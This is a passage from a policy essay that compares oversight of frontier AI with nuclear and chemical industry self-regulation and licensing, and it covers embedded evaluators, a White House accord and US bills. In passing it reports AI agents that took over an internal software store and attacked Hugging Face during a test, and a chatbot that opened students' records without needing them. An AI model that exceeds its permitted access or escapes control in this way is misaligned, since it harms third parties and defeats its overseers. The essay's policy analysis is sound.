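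But emissions are a poor guide to accidents, and an accident had prompted the programme. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published one study of members' pollution and another of their accidents. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent but cut accidents by about 69 per cent. Both estimates depend on how well they allowed for the kinds of companies that joined. If the estimates are right, Responsible Care was much better at preventing accidents than one would infer from King and Lenox's study, possibly because an explosion is expensive for a company and makes the news, whereas routine emissions cost it very little.

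By 2002 the association had also replaced the scheme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, called the scheme's mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable, given that it may have begun as a way to head off regulation. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King now thinks effective schemes need pressure from government or campaigners, and usually outside checks on compliance. He also cites a federal report that credited his work with Lenox for helping the scheme achieve its promise.

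### Testing AI against the two schemes

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, compare the conditions under which the two schemes worked. Those conditions also apply to the companies that build frontier AI:

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | A few dozen utilities | About 180 companies | Six signed the White House accord |
| Shared reputation | One meltdown threatened every plant | The public blamed the whole industry | Partly shared |
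| Real sanctions | Exposure to peers, higher premiums, reports to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association never used | None agreed |
| Regulator behind the scheme | The NRC could close a plant | None enforced the codes | No American agency licenses models |
| Weak competition | Regulation limited it | No | No |

AI's main advantage for industry self-regulation is the small number of companies that would need to join. Victor points out that a few companies could cover most of the frontier, which the United States and China dominate. But he warns that the number will grow if companies wait. An American scheme would also leave out Chinese developers.

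In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), the management scholar Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are hostages of one another and should look to the nuclear industry for a blueprint. He asks whether they can act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. His comparison is right in one respect, since a disaster at one AI company could bring restrictions on all of them.

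But his main example is about competition. If one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, he writes, others may feel compelled to follow. Utilities in the 1980s had no such reason to copy a careless one. Most sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators controlled, so they lost little by sharing what they knew or taking longer over repairs. Being hostages also gave them a reason to restrain one another. An AI company, by contrast, can gain customers by presenting itself as safer than a rival that has just had an accident.

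Sanctions in AI are weaker still. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut. An AI scheme has no comparable regulator to receive a bad report. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that the federal government's testing centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government no longer seems able to intervene credibly. This is somewhat too bleak, because AI companies have legal duties in Europe and California, but neither set of rules works like the NRC's power to close a plant.

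### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let "embedded evaluators" work inside them. Anthropic promised these outsiders access comparable to an employee's, so that they could follow training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Sam Altman quickly pledged the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not appear to meet.

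OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to check OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings.

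In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but says the access is nothing like an employee's. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an evaluator's main job. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so the access may widen.

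Evaluators also need employees who will tell them where to look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this (CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct, but employees who believe Balesni's will say less to evaluators.

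The companies and evaluators have also argued about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. But until early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that it lets evaluators decide what to publish if it has worked with them before, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes only confidential information and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

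INPO's inspections can put pressure on nuclear plants even though their ratings are not published, because INPO shares the ratings with rival chief executives and an insurer and can take a bad case to the NRC. An AI company receives evaluators' full findings, but the people who could put pressure on it may see only a redacted version. Evaluators could keep trade secrets out of public reports and still send a complete copy to a government body with the power to act.

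INPO's inspectors can also compare plants across the industry. AI companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, to protect company secrets. This would make it hard for anyone to notice that one company still allows a practice the others have stopped. Victor expects few AI companies would lend their best engineers to inspect a rival, as utilities do, but he thinks enough engineers care about alignment to staff an independent body.

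Even independent evaluators with full access would know less than a nuclear inspector, who has seen many well-run plants. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results apply much beyond the settings tested. Evaluators can more easily check whether a company kept its promises, but OpenAI's agreements leave out that job.

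### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they break into other systems;
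- an internal team that checks these controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or choose a method of testing. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and agree on its own tests, much as members of Responsible Care assessed themselves. An outside auditor is still better than a form signed by the chief executive. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually make their audits comparable.

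The companies in the accord agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. As of early December, none of these deadlines had passed. OpenAI's four agreements were the accord's most concrete result at that point, and the company presents them as fulfilling it.

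### Do voluntary schemes delay binding rules?

Critics worry that politicians will treat an accord like this as a substitute for law. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI companies have to make decisions in the public interest. Brookings has also published an article on the accord, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*.

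The chemical industry's history partly supports this worry. The association behind Responsible Care began in the nineteenth century partly to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it kept that aim. But the programme did not prevent the American accident rule of 1992, and INPO has always worked alongside the NRC. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman said the body would supplement strong federal regulation.

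Victor replies to critics that regulation has two jobs. The first is to learn about new risks and spread good practice, as INPO does. The second is to impose rules and punish companies that break them. He thinks AI companies should start on the first job themselves, because they employ many of the experts and the federal government shows little sign of acting. City Journal also considers self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures, and notes that most voters in both parties do not know which party has the better plan for AI.

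This is a good argument for starting voluntary inspections now, but it does not rebut Wheeler's objection to stopping there. Victor himself says that industries regulate themselves partly because they fear tougher government rules. If the accord convinces Congress that no law is needed, the companies will have less reason to keep to the accord.

Binding rules can also improve a voluntary scheme without replacing it. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined. AI has no comparable public record of small failures. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university whose chatbot had opened students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault but did not record it, because no rule required them to. She wants laws that require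 companies to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline and accept independent audits that cover testing as well as released products. If every company reported its incidents, researchers could check whether the accord's signatories have fewer than companies that never signed.

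## Licensing and inspection: what strict oversight achieved and what it cost

The registration and audits that August wants for AI are mild compared with nuclear regulation. In the United States, building or running a commercial reactor requires permission from the NRC, which keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down. People who want AI regulated like reactors usually have this system in mind but seldom discuss its costs.

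### How the United States regulates a reactor

A company that wants to build a reactor sends the NRC a safety analysis of the site, the design and the accidents the plant should withstand. The agency's engineers and an independent advisory committee review it, and local people can ask for a hearing. For decades a company had to apply first for a construction permit and then, after spending most of the money, for an operating licence. Since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together, but before it loads fuel it must still show that it built what the NRC approved. An operating licence lasts 40 years and can be renewed. The operator can make small changes on its own but needs approval for any that would undermine the original safety analysis.

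The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and extended the practice after Three Mile Island. The inspectors can walk into the control room unannounced, watch maintenance work and read the logs. The agency moves them to another site after some years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. If they find something serious, the NRC can suspend the licence at once. It can act before an accident happens, as it did at Peach Bottom.

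Nuclear liability works differently from liability in most industries. In 1957 private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, and companies would not build without more protection. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the industry would have to pay and made the operator responsible for claims, even if a supplier was at fault. Each site now buys $500 million of cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every US reactor owner has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle any damage beyond that.

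The pool guarantees victims some money and gives each owner a financial interest in how the others run their plants. But the cap means the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 Japan's government estimated compensation for the Fukushima accident at 7.9 trillion yen, then nearly $70 billion, more than four times the American limit.

Aircraft regulation also starts with approval, but one design approval covers many aircraft. The FAA certifies the design, then the production system, and then each aircraft as it leaves the factory. The manufacturer's own staff do much of the detailed work. Airlines, pilots and mechanics need separate certificates. The FAA can order a repair to every aircraft of a type or ground them all, as it did with the 737 MAX for 20 months. A manufacturer can spread the cost of certification over thousands of nearly identical aircraft, whereas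 American utilities mostly built reactors that differed from one another.

### The safety record

Nobody has shown that radiation from an accident at an American commercial reactor killed a member of the public. This is a good record, but we can't tell from it how much the NRC contributed, for the same reasons that INPO's contribution was hard to measure.

A near miss in 2002 shows how the system can fail even when all its parts are in place. The NRC had learned of cracks in the reactor lids of several plants and wanted the other plants checked by the end of 2001. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose relief valve had stuck open in 1977. The owner asked for more time, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining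 to hold back the cooling water.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. There had been other signs, such as rust and boric acid clogging the filters in the containment building. The NRC had inspectors on site and the legal power to close the plant, but it gave the owner the benefit of the doubt, much as NASA's managers did when they required the engineers to prove that *Challenger* was unsafe.

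### Why reactors became so expensive

Critics of strict oversight often blame it for ending reactor construction in the United States. Construction costs did rise steeply. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares "overnight" costs, which leave out interest on loans. Some American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost under $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 prices. A few reactors that utilities finished after Three Mile Island cost around ten times as much.

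Regulation caused some of this directly. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the NRC required better separation of electrical cables, and after Three Mile Island it ordered many more changes. Builders of half-finished plants had to redesign them and sometimes tear out completed work. Delay also adds interest. Suppose a company borrows $5 billion evenly over the construction period at 8 per cent a year. With interest, the plant will cost about $6.4 billion if construction takes six years and $8.4 billion if it takes twelve.

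Jack Devanney, the critic of risk assessment, also blames the rule that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". He argues that if regulators demand whatever safety the industry can afford, the industry will have to spend every saving on more safety, and nuclear power can never become cheaper than its rivals.

But growth in electricity demand also slowed after the 1973 oil shock, and interest rates rose, so utilities cancelled reactors or built them more slowly. Brooks and Liscow, in *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), found that the real cost of a mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. The NRC does not regulate highways, so part of the rise in reactor costs may have come from whatever made construction in general more expensive.

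*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), by Eash-Gates and colleagues, attributes more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. These figures do not cleanly separate the costs of bad management from those of regulation, because the NRC's demands for inspection and paperwork can also add to the cost of supervision.

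South Korea's experience is evidence that licensing does not have to make reactors unaffordable. Lovering and her colleagues found that costs there fell somewhat while one utility repeatedly built similar designs, though critics have questioned the figures because they came from the industry.

The Vogtle plant in Georgia is further evidence of this. Its two new reactors were the first that an American company finished under a combined licence, which was supposed to prevent expensive surprises. They still cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion and came into service about seven years late. Construction had begun before the detailed drawings were complete, many prefabricated sections were defective, and the main contractor went bankrupt. Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the rise in American reactor costs, but no study has convincingly separated its effect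 from that of other causes.

### The harm from burning coal instead

When a country builds fewer reactors, it usually burns more fossil fuel. *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated that accidents and air pollution in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and less than 0.1 from nuclear power. A large reactor produces a terawatt-hour in roughly six or seven weeks.

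A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, replacing it with coal would cause nearly 200 deaths a year, and replacing it with gas about 22. If strict rules had kept ten such reactors from operating for 30 years, and coal had replaced them, the rules would have caused about 58,000 deaths. The World Health Organization and other agencies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation.

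This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many reactors the rules kept from being built, and newer coal plants are cleaner. The rules may also have prevented an accident. But there is direct evidence that stricter oversight caused some harm from coal pollution in at least one case. The economist Edson Severnini studied the Tennessee Valley, where two nuclear plants shut in 1985 after the NRC stepped up its inspections. Coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity, and babies born in the places where pollution rose most had lower birth weights.

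Germany's reactor closures are a poor example of the harm strict oversight can do, although people often mention them. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated that replacing the reactors, largely with coal, caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. But Germany closed them because politicians decided to abandon nuclear power, not because inspectors found them unsafe.

### Loosening the rules to power AI

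The US government has recently tried to make nuclear licensing faster, partly because AI data centres need so much electricity. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up reviews. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. Another order that day promoted reactors for AI data centres at federal sites. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart.

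Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object to this in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They argue that governments are using a supposed AI race to justify weakening nuclear safety rules that were based on lessons from accidents. They also criticise plans to write licensing documents with generative AI. Preparing a safety analysis makes engineers think through how a plant could fail, and a company that generates the document automatically may skip that work. The Nimrod's safety case is an example of this danger.

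Their warning about deadlines is less conclusive, because a slow review is not necessarily a careful one. However, faster licensing may achieve less than its supporters hope, because a quick decision from the NRC will not make electricity cheap if poor management and low productivity caused much of the rise in costs.

### The case for licensing AI

The strongest reason to license reactors is that accidents can badly hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and this applies to AI as well. An AI company gets the revenue from releasing a model early, while outsiders such as Hugging Face bear some of the damage if it goes wrong. Lawsuits only partly correct this, because no company can pay more than it owns. A company that would go bankrupt after a $500 billion disaster has no further financial reason to avoid one ten times as large.

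Some harms, such as the theft of a model's weights, also cannot be undone, so a regulator that has to wait for proof of harm may act too late to prevent them.

Competition makes this worse. A company might want three more months of testing but fear losing customers to a rival that releases sooner. A rule that binds both removes that disadvantage, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory independent audits.

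### Resilience instead of licensing

These arguments support binding rules, but not necessarily a requirement to get permission first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against such a requirement in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to put inventions to use. They accept that AI will cause serious harm, but they think people can keep control of it and that policy should not rely on predictions of a sudden leap to superhuman machines.

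Their main objection is that licensing tries to keep dangerous abilities in a few hands, which becomes harder as the cost of training a given ability falls. If it succeeds for a while, it leaves society dependent on a handful of companies, so a fault in one model could affect everyone at once. And if a model escapes the controls, society will have had little practice dealing with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm from any source and recover from it. For example, email providers can filter fraudulent messages whether or not an AI model wrote them. A model asked to write a marketing email often has too little information to identify a fraudulent customer, so the defence works better in the email system than in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and help for people who defend computer systems.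 They point out that these measures are useful even if their forecast is wrong.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the case for resilience, because the company shut out the agents before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. But most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and potential victims cannot easily prepare for abilities that nobody outside the developer has seen. Resilience also depends on society surviving each failure and learning from it, as aviation did. Advocates of licensing doubt that this would hold for the worst AI accidents.

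Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a regulator could require companies to report dangerous internal models without deciding which ones they may build. This is a strong reply. Both sides can support reporting and outside inspection, which narrows the disagreement to whether a government should be able to withhold permission before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

### What would the government license?

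An NRC licence covers a reactor at a particular site. It is less clear what a licence for a frontier model would cover, because a developer can retrain the model, connect it to new tools or use its answers to train another model. A regulator could not keep up if every change needed approval, but without any such approvals a company could get a licence for a harmless model and then make it dangerous.

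Licensing companies instead of models avoids part of this problem but requires deciding which businesses count as AI companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, proposed in October that AI companies should need a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Companies would also have to demonstrate in government facilities that high-risk systems are safe before releasing them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), her framework does not define "AI company". It is therefore unclear whether a bank that trains its own fraud detector would count as one.

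Licensing can also protect large companies from competitors, because they can bear a fixed cost more easily. Supporters of narrower laws answer that small firms would be exempt. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, his fellow Republican Scott Franklin says that their FRONTIER Act covers only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Its main duties apply to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A compliance bill of $20 million would be 2 per cent of that, which is unlikely to decide who can compete. An exemption is less helpful if the regulator can refuse permission, since established companies would then have a strong reason to lobby for tests that suit their own models.

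The industry often makes a different argument about cost, that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The argument supports uniform rules, which a single strict licence would also provide.

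The benefits lost by delaying AI are the closest counterpart to the deaths from coal. If AI would help find a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, delaying that treatment by three months would lead to about 2,500 more deaths. But people could keep using earlier models during a safety review, so they would lose only what the new model adds. Reactor rules did so much harm because the alternative was coal, whose dangers were well known. Nobody has comparable figures for delaying an AI model, and the harm is probably much greater for a model that designs drugs than for one that is slightly better at writing advertisements.

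### AI law at the end of 2026

None of the main laws on frontier models works like a reactor licence. The table compares four existing laws with the most developed bill in Congress.

| Law or bill | Prior approval | On-site inspection | Independent audit | Shutdown power | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but developers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk | No resident inspectors; the Commission can demand access to a model | Not required by the Act for general-purpose models | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Fines; separate EU rules cover defective software |
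| California, SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Fines; no new right for victims to sue |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, but large developers must file a disclosure statement | No | No | No | Fines; no new right for victims to sue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No | Apparently yes | No | Fines |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No, but large developers must register | No resident inspectors; auditors get access to staff and systems | Yes, every year | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Fines; outside verifiers are immune from most lawsuits |

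The three state laws mainly require companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The Illinois law appears to be the only one that requires an outside audit. Illinois passed it shortly before the first draft of the federal bill appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In Europe, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. None of these laws creates anything like the Price-Anderson pool.

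Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor to check each year that they follow it. The largest would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

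The registration rule in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a statement. This falls short of a licence, because the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the bill gives no official the job of approving the model. The responsible official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers need less computing power each year to reach a given ability.

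The verifiers are the nearest thing to resident inspectors. They could ask for records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and the government simultaneously, at least every six months. However, the company chooses and pays its own verifier, so verifiers may compete by being lenient. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Price-Anderson also limits liability, but it gives victims a fund in return.

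The bill's safety standard also differs from the nuclear one. A company would have to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The NRC must first ensure "adequate protection" of the public, whatever the cost. It weighs costs against benefits only for safety improvements beyond that level. A very useful AI model could therefore meet the bill's standard despite a risk that would be unacceptable in a reactor.

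Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a present or impending risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Under such a rule, the NRC could not have closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant just because its operators were asleep. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

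The bill's reporting duty might have done more to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A company would have to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI's agents took over the internal software store in late June, two weeks before the attack. If the takeover counted as a loss of control, the government would have heard in time to ask questions. But the bill does not define the term, and a company could argue that the agents were still inside a test.

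### Changes since October

Congress had passed none of these proposals by the start of December, but Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections and Trahan had begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The July version would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Her new outline, released on 19 November, would let states keep stricter laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without Obernolte, and the new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

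On the same day, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would combine outside checks and fines with emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would leave states free to go further.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would make political abuse harder, as Amodei had asked, but it would also add a step when time might be short, as it was during the attack on Hugging Face.

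Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack came out of a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

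Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for frontier safety rules in both parties, but predicts that the division between a Democratic Congress and a Republican president will make their scope and timing uncertain.
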